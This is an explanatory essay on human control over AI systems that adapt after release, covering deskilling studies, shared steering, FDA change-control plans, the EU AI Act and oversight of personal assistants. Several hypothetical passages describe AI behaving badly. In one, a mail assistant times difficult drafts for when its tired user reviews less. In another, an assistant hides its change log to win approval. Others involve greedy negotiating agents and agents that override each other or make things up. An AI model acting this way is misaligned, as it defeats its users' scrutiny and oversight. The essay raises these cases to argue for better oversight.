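Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, represent a user's picture of a system as a function *m*: *x* → {T, F}, which gives T if the user trusts the system to get input *x* right and F if not. Users build this picture, imperfectly, over many interactions. It lets them accept the system's advice in some cases and rely on their own judgement in others, which can make the user and system together more accurate than either alone.

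An update can upset this arrangement even if it improves the system. Suppose a manager reviews 100 applications, 80 from people with ordinary careers and 20 from people changing career. A decision counts as right if a careful panel would have agreed with it. On her own, the manager is right 90 per cent of the time with both groups. She has learned that the old software is good with ordinary careers and poor with career changers, so she accepts its decisions on the 80 and makes the other 20 herself.

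| Who decides | Ordinary careers (of 80) | Career changers (of 20) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software alone | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Old software and manager | 76 | 18 | 94 |
| New software alone | 68 | 19 | 87 |
| New software and manager with her old habits | 68 | 18 | 86 |
| New software and manager with new habits | 72 | 19 | 91 |

The new software is slightly better than the old, but the number of right decisions falls from 94 to 86 because the manager still trusts it on the wrong applications. If she finds out what has changed, she can recover some of the loss by judging the applicants with ordinary careers herself, but she then has to read 80 applications instead of 20.

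Bansal and colleagues want developers to keep updates compatible with what users have come to expect, which in this example would mean avoiding new mistakes on ordinary careers. However, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) explain in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* that the more closely a new model has to agree with the old one, the more accuracy it loses. Adjusting the training to particular users improved this trade-off by around 20 per cent on average and by up to 300 per cent for some. This makes sense because users rely on a system for different cases. A manager who used the software only for career changers would not be affected by new mistakes on ordinary careers.

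Such remedies work best for updates that arrive on a known date, when a manager can try the new version on some old applications. When a system learns continuously, there is no obvious moment for such a test. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, says that both drivers and self-driving cars can improve control over time. Drivers gain experience and training, while cars that use AI learn to follow human reasons better. But one kind of learning can undo the other. Suppose a driver has learned over a year that her car brakes late for cyclists, so she watches for them. The car then learns to brake earlier for cyclists and, as a side effect, later for parked vans. It may now serve her better overall, but her experience leads her to watch for cyclists when she should be watching for parked vans.

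### Skills that people lose or never acquire

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and afterwards used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

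The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before they began using AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed about the same.

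The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed between the autumn and the winter. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as possible explanations. It found no other direct evidence of clinical skill loss. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against blaming AI alone.

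*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from a Norwegian trial. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted the examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
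|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change. Neither group's skill changed measurably, and both intervals exclude a drop as large as the one in the Polish study, where the odds ratio was 0.69. But the two studies counted different things, and three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

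The results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. They also cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when they had AI help. The Polish doctors may therefore have kept their skill but searched less thoroughly. This is only mildly reassuring for human control, because people have to supervise AI while they are using it.

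People who are new to a task face a different danger, that they may never learn it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a programming library new to all of them. A random half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 per cent gap, and had not completed the tasks significantly faster.

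The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that anyone who supervises AI-written code needs. Practice probably explains this. The median programmer without the assistant ran into three errors while working and had to solve them, while the median programmer with it met only one. The results also varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
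|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and repair the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

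Participants who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. But these groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been keener to learn. The trial was short, and nobody needed the library for their job. Shen and Tamkin expect that AI agents, which leave even less for the programmer to do, would harm learning more, but they did not test any.

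An experiment with logic puzzles suggests the same thing. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used AI help more when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Here too, people who would have struggled anyway may have been more likely to ask.

Good work done with AI does not show whether a person could do it alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and points out that a programmer who practises with AI can hand in the same work as one who lets AI do the practice. Yao's results suggest that supervised contests that ban AI admit the first kind of programmer and exclude the second. An employer who sees only assisted work has no such test, and so cannot tell which employees would catch a fault. It is also unknown how common this problem is. According to *Toward Measuring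 AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and the vast records of everyday AI use do not show what people learn.

### Two ways to share a steering wheel

One way to keep people attentive and in practice is to let them keep doing part of the task. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this with 24 drivers in a simulator. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation apply force to the steering wheel at the same time, so the driver can feel which way the automation is steering. In *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time. The automation yields control when the driver turns the wheel firmly enough, and gradually takes over again once the driver has relaxed for more than a second.

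Each person drove once without automation and four times in each automated mode, along a country road where the car had to keep overtaking slower traffic. The car held a steady 50 km/h, and drivers controlled only the steering. During every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit the motorcycle if the driver had not intervened. After each drive, people rated from 1 to 10 how far they had felt in control, responsible and understood by the car, among other things.

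Under shared control, drivers reacted to the fault much sooner, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also intervened more often, needed less force at the most difficult moments and did not come as close to a collision. However, the steering was no smoother, and the driver and the automation pushed against each other just as much. The researchers had to define a reaction and an intervention differently for the two modes, which may account for part of the difference.

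The drivers' ratings matched their behaviour poorly. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between the two and confirmed only one, that drivers felt less understood when they and the automation pushed harder against each other. Contrary to another prediction, later reactions within the same mode went with stronger feelings of control. Complacency might explain this, since people who feel in control may watch less carefully. But drivers reacted more quickly under shared control and, in an exploratory analysis, also gave it higher ratings for control. George and colleagues offer another explanation, that a late reaction requires a bigger turn of the wheel, which may feel more like control than a small early correction.

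Drivers who felt that the car understood them were mistaken. It followed a fixed path, which happened to suit them, and did not adapt to anyone. They also felt responsible in both modes, apparently because the researchers had told them beforehand to intervene if the car behaved unsafely. If being told is enough, a manufacturer could make drivers feel responsible for faults they have little chance of preventing.

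The drivers were mostly young people from one university, and they spent only about 15 minutes in the experimental drives. George and colleagues call for longer studies because both drivers and software change over days of use.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's own actions the *sense of agency*. They measure it by asking people about it, or indirectly, for instance by testing how close together in time an action and its effect seem. Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that research on this feeling supports the tracking condition, which concerns whether a system's actions fit a person's intentions. In some experiments, people felt more agency when a computer helped them do a task well than when they had full direct control and did it badly. In others, people still felt agency when a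 system overrode what they were trying to do at that moment but served their larger goal. Tiebosch concludes that the sense of agency also depends largely on whether a system's actions fit a person's intentions.

But tracking also requires that the system would respond if the person's reasons changed, and a person may feel in control even when it would not. A child with a toy steering wheel in the back of a car may feel in control as long as she turns it whenever the road bends. If she wanted to go home instead of to the beach, the car would still go to the beach. The feeling is even less reliable as evidence of control when a system adapts to its user. A video feed can come to match what its user wants by learning her preferences or by changing them, and she may feel equally in control in both cases.

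People can also have control without feeling it. An official who writes a traffic rule has some control over every self-driving car that obeys it, but doesn't feel that control when one stops at a red light. Lucy, whose car swerved around a wreck she had not seen in the fog, may have felt for a moment that the car had taken control from her, although it was carrying out her plan to get home safely.

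Ratings of how much in control people feel would be better evidence if researchers deliberately changed what people wanted. Midway through a study, they could ask half the drivers to leave more room when overtaking, then check whether the car adapted. If those drivers felt just as much in control when the car had not adapted, their ratings would not reflect whether it was doing what they wanted.

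The sense of agency may matter more for the tracing condition, which requires somebody to understand their own responsibility. George and colleagues cite research in which people who felt they had not caused an action were less willing to accept responsibility for its outcome. On this view, a sense of agency may help motivate a person to use their control, but it does not prove that they have it.

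### When a system learns its user's weaknesses

A system that learns from one person will also learn where that person is weak, and this can help the person stay in control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention drivers who begin to speed because they have steering assistance, and suggest that the car could draw their attention back to the road or switch to a safe fallback mode. Similarly, a coding assistant could detect that a programmer accepts one kind of code without reading it, and ask about that code before writing more.

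But a system can also make a weakness permanent by compensating for it. Suppose a manager judges people returning from a long career break correctly 60 per cent of the time, while the hiring software is right 80 per cent of the time. The company will make fewer mistakes if the software handles all of these applications. But the manager would then get no practice judging these applicants, and would not find out if the software's accuracy fell to 50 per cent after retraining. The company could instead have her judge one in ten of the applications before she sees the score. This would cause about two extra mistakes per 100 applications, but keep her in practice and give the company a regular check on the software.

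What a system learns about a user's weakness can also work against her. Suppose the mail assistant's user rewrites 30 per cent of difficult drafts in the morning but only 5 per cent after five o'clock, when she is tired. Since unchanged drafts count as successes, an assistant that can choose when to show her a draft will learn to hold the difficult ones until the evening. Its success rate on them rises from 70 to 95 per cent, although the drafts are no better and nobody designed it to avoid her scrutiny. If its designers had rewarded it for the mistakes she caught, it would have used the same information to show her those drafts in the morning.

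## Control over how the system changes

Control over what a system does now is different from control over how it may change. A mail assistant that needs its user's approval to send anything may still learn to hold difficult drafts until the evening. The user controls which emails are sent, but nobody approved the change in when she sees the drafts. Conversely, a hospital may let a patient monitor sound alarms without asking anyone, yet forbid any change to its software until engineers have tested it.

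Van de Poel observes that most ethical principles for AI concern what a system does. He proposes adding *meta-values*, which limit how a system may change.

### Why good design at the start is not enough

Van de Poel traces unintended consequences to carelessness, ignorance or indeterminacy. A designer who never checks whether the mail assistant is becoming curt is careless. If nobody could reasonably have known that tired users approve more drafts, the cause is ignorance. An outcome is indeterminate if it depends on future events and choices. When the assistant goes on sale, its user has not yet promised to write references for her students, so no research at that point could show which rules her copy will end up with.

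He concedes that it is often hard to tell ignorance from indeterminacy, and leaves open whether a system's future is unsettled or only unknown. In both cases, the practical problem is that designers cannot predict how the system will develop. If they could, they would not need to let it learn.

Designing a system for fairness or privacy addresses a lack of care, but it does little about the other two causes. A system can serve a value at first and then adapt until it no longer does. For example, hiring software meant to widen the range of people a company hires might start to give lower scores to applicants with a regional accent.

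Researchers in *machine ethics* hope to solve this by giving machines moral reasoning, so that they keep their own development within bounds. Van de Poel objects that nobody understands human moral abilities well enough to build them into a machine. That was a judgement about the field in 2023, and progress could overturn it. He also objects that, even if such progress were made, a machine with moral abilities would face the same unsettled future, and that attempts to control an environment more tightly have often produced complex systems whose closely connected parts are vulnerable to unexpected events.

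This second objection identifies a risk that is greater for some safeguards than for others. A fixed rule that stops the mail assistant from answering condolence letters adds very little complexity. The objection is stronger against a moral sense that itself learns. If the assistant learned what counts as kind from the drafts its user approved, its standard of kindness would drift along with its drafts.

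### Meta-values and stored versions

Van de Poel wants people to control a system's development from outside. His main meta-values are:

- *Monitoring*: people can observe how the system changes throughout its life.
- *Reversibility*: people can return the system to an earlier state.
- *Transparency*: people can find out how and why it changed.
- *Accountability*: somebody answers for the way it changed.

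Designers should build users' controls over how a system changes as hard constraints that the system cannot alter. Suppose a mail assistant keeps a log of its changes, and users who read the log reject more drafts. If the assistant is rewarded for approval, it could learn to make the log harder to find unless a hard constraint prevents this.

He leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off the list because people's views of what is fair or harmful vary with context and may change. Locking in today's views would make a system harder to correct. But the meta-values are not enough without such views, because someone still has to judge which changes are bad enough to reverse.

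A system could store copies of itself as it develops so that people can reverse changes. People would also need to know what went wrong, both to choose the right copy and to prevent it from happening again. An explanation of a single decision is not enough. Hiring software might report that it gave a candidate a low score because of her tone of voice, without revealing that tone of voice began to affect scores only after the retraining in March.

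Returning to a stored copy works best when a single identifiable change caused the fault. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o within days because it could go back to an earlier version. The mail assistant has changed in hundreds of small steps, some of them welcome. Last year's copy would write more warmly, but it would also refuse references again, and the user would have to repeat the seven corrections that fixed that.

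Van de Poel also wants designers to let people intervene in a system while it is in use. Engineers often limit this freedom to make systems safer. The lock-out switch on a chain saw, for example, forces people to hold the saw in a particular way. He accepts this for chain saws but thinks people need more freedom with a system that changes itself, because they will have to respond to surprises. This freedom also lets users follow priorities that differ from the designer's, and lets later users adapt the system as values change.

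The same freedom allows misuse, because a manager who can undo a bad retraining can also undo a good one, such as one that removed a bias against older applicants. Van de Poel replies that designers should weigh this case by case, and that some misuse may be worth accepting to keep that freedom. He regards releasing an adaptive system as an experiment on society, so he does not expect to foresee everything it will do and aims to keep it correctable.

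### What going back does not restore

Van de Poel applies reversibility to the system and not to its consequences, because he thinks it unrealistic to demand that every consequence be reversible. This is a serious limit for technologies that adapt to their users, because the users adapt too and cannot be restored to an earlier state as the system can.

Restoring an earlier version of a system can even make results worse for a while. The manager in the hiring example adjusted to her company's new software by judging ordinary careers herself and leaving career changers to the software. If the company restores the old software, which judges only 10 of the 20 career changers correctly, and she keeps her new habits, she will get 72 of the 80 ordinary careers right, and the total will be 82. She and the old software previously got 94 right.

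Changes in what a user wants can also undo the reversal. After ten outrageous items, the user of the video feed values outrage at 10 and calm at 6. If the company returns the feed to its first-day state, one experiment with an outrageous item, instead of the two it took the first time, will now be enough to make it show her only outrageous items.

A company can limit this problem by trying a change on a few users first, so that fewer people are affected in ways it cannot reverse. It can also treat a return to an old version as another change, and give users a warning and time to practise.

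### Letting affected people correct the system

Stored versions help only if somebody notices that something has gone wrong, and the people who notice are often those on the receiving end. *Contestability* usually means that people can challenge an automated decision about them, ideally before it takes effect. Kuilman and co-authors, who want objections to lead to real changes in the system, suggest that designers look for the fault in three places:

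- the *context*, meaning the data and circumstances that the system takes into account
- the *goal* it pursues
- *saliency*, meaning the features and patterns to which it gives weight

Suppose an applicant with a regional accent complains about a low score from the hiring software. If the training interviews included too few people who speak as she does, the fault is in the context, and the company would need to collect more interviews. If the software gives higher scores to people who resemble current staff when the employer wants variety, the goal is wrong, and the company would need to choose a new target. If the software gives weight to tone of voice, which it should ignore, the company would need to remove the sound.

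Kuilman and co-authors want a person to make this diagnosis. A program that selected which objections mattered would still have to identify what is relevant, which was the original difficulty. They also want designers to record each conflict and the reason for their solution, so that later designers can reconsider the solution.

Unlike consultation before release, the proposal lets people object to problems that nobody foresaw, such as the navigation system Kuilman mentions that directed drivers through Californian wildfires. But people need enough information to object, and the applicants in the example never see their scores. The process may also be too slow for software that is retrained every month. And people who have come to enjoy outrage because of their feed will have no complaint about it.

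### Why correction gets harder with time

The *Collingridge dilemma*, named after the technology scholar David Collingridge, is that people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, it has become difficult to change. Kuilman calls this growing difficulty *entrenchment* and connects it with research on organisations, which describes three stages in which choices are open at first, earlier choices then narrow later ones, and lock-in finally follows.

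In the first month, the hiring company can drop the software and return to ordinary interviews. Three years later, it may have dismissed its recruiters and based its pay bands on the software's scores, and its newer managers may never have chosen a candidate without those scores. These changes would make the software harder to drop, even if the software itself were no harder to alter.

Kuilman also worries that people stop being able to imagine an alternative. Environmental researchers describe a similar loop in which people who spend less time in nature may become less willing to support protecting it, so more of it is lost. On this view, even removing a technology would not undo its entrenchment, because society has changed in the meantime. AI makes the problem more urgent because it spreads quickly. Kuilman points to ChatGPT, which changed office work within about a year, whereas infrastructure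 can take decades to build.

One remedy is *interoperability*, the ability of rival products to work together. Email is interoperable, so people can change provider and still write to everyone they know, but people who leave a messaging app may lose touch with their contacts. Another remedy is to limit scale, for instance by capping the number of users on a platform. Kuilman admits that some harms appear only at large scale, so a cap could prevent people from discovering them.

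Adaptive products give users another reason to stay, because a user who leaves the mail assistant loses everything it has learned about her. A profile that she could take to a rival would make leaving easier, but it would also carry over the curt habits unless she could read and edit it first.

### Approving changes before they happen

Regulators of medical devices have had to find a practical answer. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs fresh authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A program that learned something significant every week would need a new application every week. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers seek approval for future changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*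 (2024) describes the process:

1. The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes that it intends to make, all within the device's intended use.
2. For each change, it sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release it. It fixes the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.
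4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device and authorises both.
5. The manufacturer makes a change and tests it. If the new version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the change.
6. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. It updates the device's labelling, informs users as needed and monitors the results.

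The plan must state whether software will make the changes automatically or people will take part, and whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. The FDA suggests setting limits on how far automatic changes may go. The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same distinctions in its summary of the new version.

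One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the monitor still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. A retrained version that meets this condition can go straight into use. In another scenario, the manufacturer finds that the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The plan did not include this change, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can advertise or sell the monitor for that purpose.

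The FDA also asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original can reveal a gradual decline that the other comparison would miss. Suppose a monitor detects 95 per cent of emergencies and each update may be at most one percentage point worse than the version before it. Five updates could each pass and together lower detection to 90 per cent.

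These plans put most of van de Poel's meta-values into practice, though reversibility gets the least attention. The FDA asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, but this is only one of many questions for manufacturers to consider. It also asks about usability, but not whether doctors are losing the ability to work without the device. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA can take legal action, including seizure, over a device that departs from an authorised plan.

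### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act covers much more than medicine, but its main duties on oversight and learning apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as software that selects job applicants. An ordinary mail assistant or video feed is not high-risk. Three of the Act's articles concern how people control systems that adapt after release.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These powers mostly concern what the system does now. A manager can reject a candidate's score, but Article 14 does not give her a say in the retraining that led to it.

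Under Article 15, providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The provider of the hiring software, for example, could exclude from the training data any list that managers approved without reading. The rule fits less well when a system changes what people want, because outputs can change someone's taste without being biased in any ordinary sense.

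Article 43 resembles the American plans. A substantial modification requires a new *conformity assessment*, the procedure for establishing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, but providers of hiring software carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The strictness of the European exemption therefore depends on the provider's own checks, at least until a regulator investigates.

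These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

### Cautious adaptation as a design rule

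Most everyday adaptive products fall outside both sets of rules, so much depends on their designers. In *Guideline 14*, Microsoft advises designers to "update and adapt cautiously". They should consider the size and speed of a change, study how it might disrupt users, and avoid new errors on tasks the system used to do well, such as those that surprised the hiring manager after the update.

For example, Microsoft (2019) describes PowerPoint Designer, which suggests layouts for slides. When it began suggesting icons too, the suggestions appeared within the feature people already used. This is an easy case because users see every suggestion and can ignore the bad ones.

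The guideline belongs to a group about behaviour over time, in which Microsoft also tells designers to design systems that learn from what users do and notify them about changes. Microsoft also recommends showing users how their actions will affect the system's future behaviour, and letting them control what it monitors. For example, when its user sends a curt draft unchanged, the mail assistant could display a message saying that it will now write more drafts like that one, and she could reply that she was only in a hurry.

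However, making changes cautiously, in small steps, can make them harder to notice. If the assistant shortened its letters by 1 per cent a week, no single week's change would disrupt anyone, but after a year the letters would be about 40 per cent shorter. A sudden change is more annoying but easier to detect and reverse. Designers who adapt a system slowly therefore need to show users the total change since some fixed date, much as the FDA compares each version with the original.

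The three approaches cover different parts of the ways in which a system can change after release:

| Kind of change | FDA plans | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Microsoft's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version from the maker | Covered if the plan lists it | New assessment if the change is substantial and unplanned | Covered most directly |
| Training on many users' data | Covered, including automatic training | Covered, with a rule on feedback loops | Notice of changes, but no way to trace them to other users |
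| Profile or memory of one user | Covered if the device adapts to a patient or hospital | Covered if it counts as continued learning, which is less clear for a simple memory | Covered by explanations and user controls |
| Adjustment within a session | Treated as part of the original device | Oversight of outputs only | Encouraged, with no specific check for drift |

Rules about change largely don't cover adaptation within a single session, as the FDA's example of an ultrasound system shows. The system adjusts its own settings during a scan to get a better picture. Because this is part of how the device works, the FDA would examine it in the original application, and the change control plan covers only retraining. That is reasonable for a scan of a few minutes, but comparing a chatbot's model before and after retraining would not detect drift within a long conversation. To detect that drift,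 testers would have to hold conversations of several hundred messages before release.

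## Personal assistants that act for their user

The rules for medical devices and high-risk systems mostly don't cover personal assistants, although few products adapt so closely to one person. The newest assistants also act for their users, and one that can book flights, answer letters and agree to contracts may commit its user to something before she knows about it.

In *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) compare AI assistants with human ones. A good human assistant takes care of visas, tickets and background research so that the employer can forget about them. But if the assistant books the wrong flights and overspends, the employer has to check everything and ends up with more work than before. Control over an AI assistant therefore has to be effective without creating too much work for the user.

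They start from the four design properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed, and restate each for a personal assistant:

- *Moral domain*: the user knows what the assistant must do and must not do.
- *Compatible representations*: the user can understand what the assistant is doing and ask about it.
- *Ability and authority*: the user, or someone else, can observe its decisions and intervene.
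- *Explicit links*: the user learns where a course of action is heading and what its consequences will be.

Designers cannot build any of this until they decide what duties the assistant has, which version of the user's wishes it serves, and whether it works only for the user.

### Duties and greedy negotiation

Roads and traffic law help define a self-driving car's domain, but a personal assistant may handle a dentist's appointment and a job offer in the same morning, and it is unclear who should decide where its domain ends. Limits strict enough for the job offer would make the assistant useless for the appointment. Widening the domain also leads to what the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox, in which people give up direct control to get better results and risk losing control altogether.

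An assistant's duties to people other than its user are especially hard to settle. Suppose two assistants negotiate how their users will share an office. If both look for terms that suit everyone, each user gets a result worth 6. If only one assistant is greedy, its user gets 8 and the other user gets 1. If both are greedy, each user gets 3. Each user does better with a greedy assistant whatever the other assistant does, but both users are worse off when both assistants are greedy than when neither is. Kuilman and colleagues worry about outcomes like this, and about one group of users bearing most of the burden. A greedy assistant can also hurt its own user, for instance by accepting a well-paid job that offers the user no chance to advance.

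Designers could include concern for others in the moral domain. The assistant would then be less useful to its user, and might still lose out whenever it dealt with a greedy assistant. The user could also excuse a harmful decision by saying that the assistant had acted for the greater good.

Good intentions may not be enough. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied users who shared resources such as a calendar or a budget, and compared a single agent serving all of them with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The teams produced worse results for the group in every setting, even when the agents could communicate. In the personal-assistant setting, the single agent fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often as the teams did. Agents in teams stalled, overrode each other's actions and made things up. These failures reflect poor coordination as well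 as greed.

### Present wishes and informed wishes

An assistant could act as a *digital twin*, copying its user's current wishes, or it could serve an *idealised* version of them, meaning what she would want with more time and knowledge. Idealisation may produce better decisions, but Kuilman and colleagues argue that it makes them harder to understand.

Suppose the assistant declines an invitation to speak abroad because its user has regretted every such trip for three years. The decision may be right, but to her it looks the same as a mistake. She can question the assistant until she understands, but that uses up the time it was supposed to save. If she trusts it instead, she no longer knows when to step in, and she may accept a bad decision because she assumes the assistant knows her better than she knows herself.

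A digital twin is easier for its user to follow, since she can compare what it does with what she wants. But it may keep her in a poor routine or fail to detect that her wishes have gradually changed.

### Whose assistant it is

An assistant can serve one person, a small group or society as a whole. In one example from Kuilman and colleagues, an assistant leaves plane tickets out of its user's travel options because other people's preferences outweigh her wish to arrive quickly. Such an assistant could be under meaningful human control without being under its user's control.

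The degree of personalisation also affects who is responsible for an assistant's behaviour. Users may be more at fault for what an assistant does if they have shaped it closely than if they use a standard one, where more of the fault lies with the designer.

These choices make each other harder. An assistant that may sign contracts and acts on its user's idealised wishes might sign a two-year lease that she does not want, although the flat would be good for her. She needs an explanation because the stakes are high. The explanation is long because it rests on wishes she has never expressed, and the assistant makes too many decisions for her to study them all. If the assistant also gives weight to other people's interests, she has to work out whether it chose the flat for her sake or for theirs.

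### Who gains

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that assistants may give users "a leg up". Kuilman and colleagues expect them to help only some people. People who guard their privacy will give an assistant less information to work with. Others hold beliefs that an assistant represents badly, or lack the time to learn to use one. Even a common standard of control could reduce control for people who differ from the typical user it assumes.

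People who refuse an assistant may lose out too. Someone who enjoys washing clothes by hand loses nothing when others buy washing machines, unless society stops allowing time for hand washing. Likewise, someone who likes to answer her own letters may have to stop once everyone else replies within seconds. An assistant can also be efficient in ways its user does not want, such as by planning her day in ten-minute blocks.

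There is already some evidence that people with weaker agents get worse deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week trading goods for the company's staff. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, each of the 69 employees had a budget of $100. Stronger models negotiated better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not notice they were losing out. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers whose agents were weaker than the seller's paid roughly 2 per cent more than buyers with equally strong agents. That is little on one purchase, but it would add up for someone whose assistant did all the shopping. Such a user would also have trouble correcting the problem, because each deal looks reasonable by itself.

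### Setting the terms in advance

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) in effect offer a reply. Their example is the Secretary Agent, which manages the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention.

The agent handles dozens of items an hour. If she spent one minute approving each of 40 items an hour, she would lose 40 minutes of every hour, and the agent would be of little use. She could instead check its decisions for patterns from time to time, but by then the harm may have happened. Over a week, most of the requests it declines might come from students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice, when her diary is already full. Each refusal would have a good reason, but together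 they would conflict with her commitment to her students. Similarly, the agent might forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each of whom had a plausible reason to see it.

Baum and colleagues therefore recommend *anticipatory oversight*. The user exercises control before the agent acts, by setting rules, limits and conditions for asking a human, and revises them afterwards. The document in which she does this is the *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content, which for the group leader might include the following:

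| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep correspondence moving, and put students' work ahead of publicity |
| Authorisation boundaries | The agent may decline meetings but may not send out unpublished work |
| Considerations | She is responsible for her students' progress |
| Escalation triggers | Ask her when a case is unusual, or after refusing three students in a week |

The agenda mostly contains distal reasons, such as long-term plans and commitments. A manager can often leave these unsaid, because an employee shares their professional background and can ask why something matters. Baum and colleagues think that a user cannot rely on this with an AI agent, so she has to write her reasons down. They may underestimate how much a language model learns about mentoring from its training, but general training doesn't include what this woman has promised her students.

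The user does not have to work out all her reasons from scratch, because many come with her roles as supervisor, colleague and member of an institution. Veluwenkamp worries that if moral reasons are the same for everyone, tracking them cannot show who is in control. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons enter the agenda through the user's roles, so the agent is tracking her reasons. They accept that this works only where somebody occupies such a role. The argument applies less to an assistant that chooses films for its user's evenings.

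### The Secretary Agent phase by phase

In the *specification* phase, the group leader writes the agenda and may test a draft on simulated messages. The agenda needs to include the reasons for its rules as well as the rules themselves. For example, the agent may normally decline journalists who write unprompted, but one of them may be an old collaborator. If the agenda explains that the rule is meant to protect the leader's time from strangers, the agent has some basis for recognising the exception.

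In the *runtime* phase, the agent works on its own, and three kinds of mechanism keep it to the agenda. Alignment shapes how the agent responds to reasons. Internal containment limits what the agent can do, whatever it is inclined to do, for instance by blocking a tool. External containment places barriers and monitors around the agent, some of which refer cases back to the user. The user still intervenes during this phase, but under conditions she set beforehand.

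In the *inspection* phase, she reads the record of what the agent did and looks for patterns across many decisions. She discovers that it has mostly refused students, and realises that mentoring matters more to her than her agenda implied. She also finds that the agenda did not say what to do when a student needed urgent help on the day a report was due to her funder. The students may also raise objections. She then revises the agenda, and the cycle begins again. Some checks take place within a working session, and others every few weeks or when her job changes.

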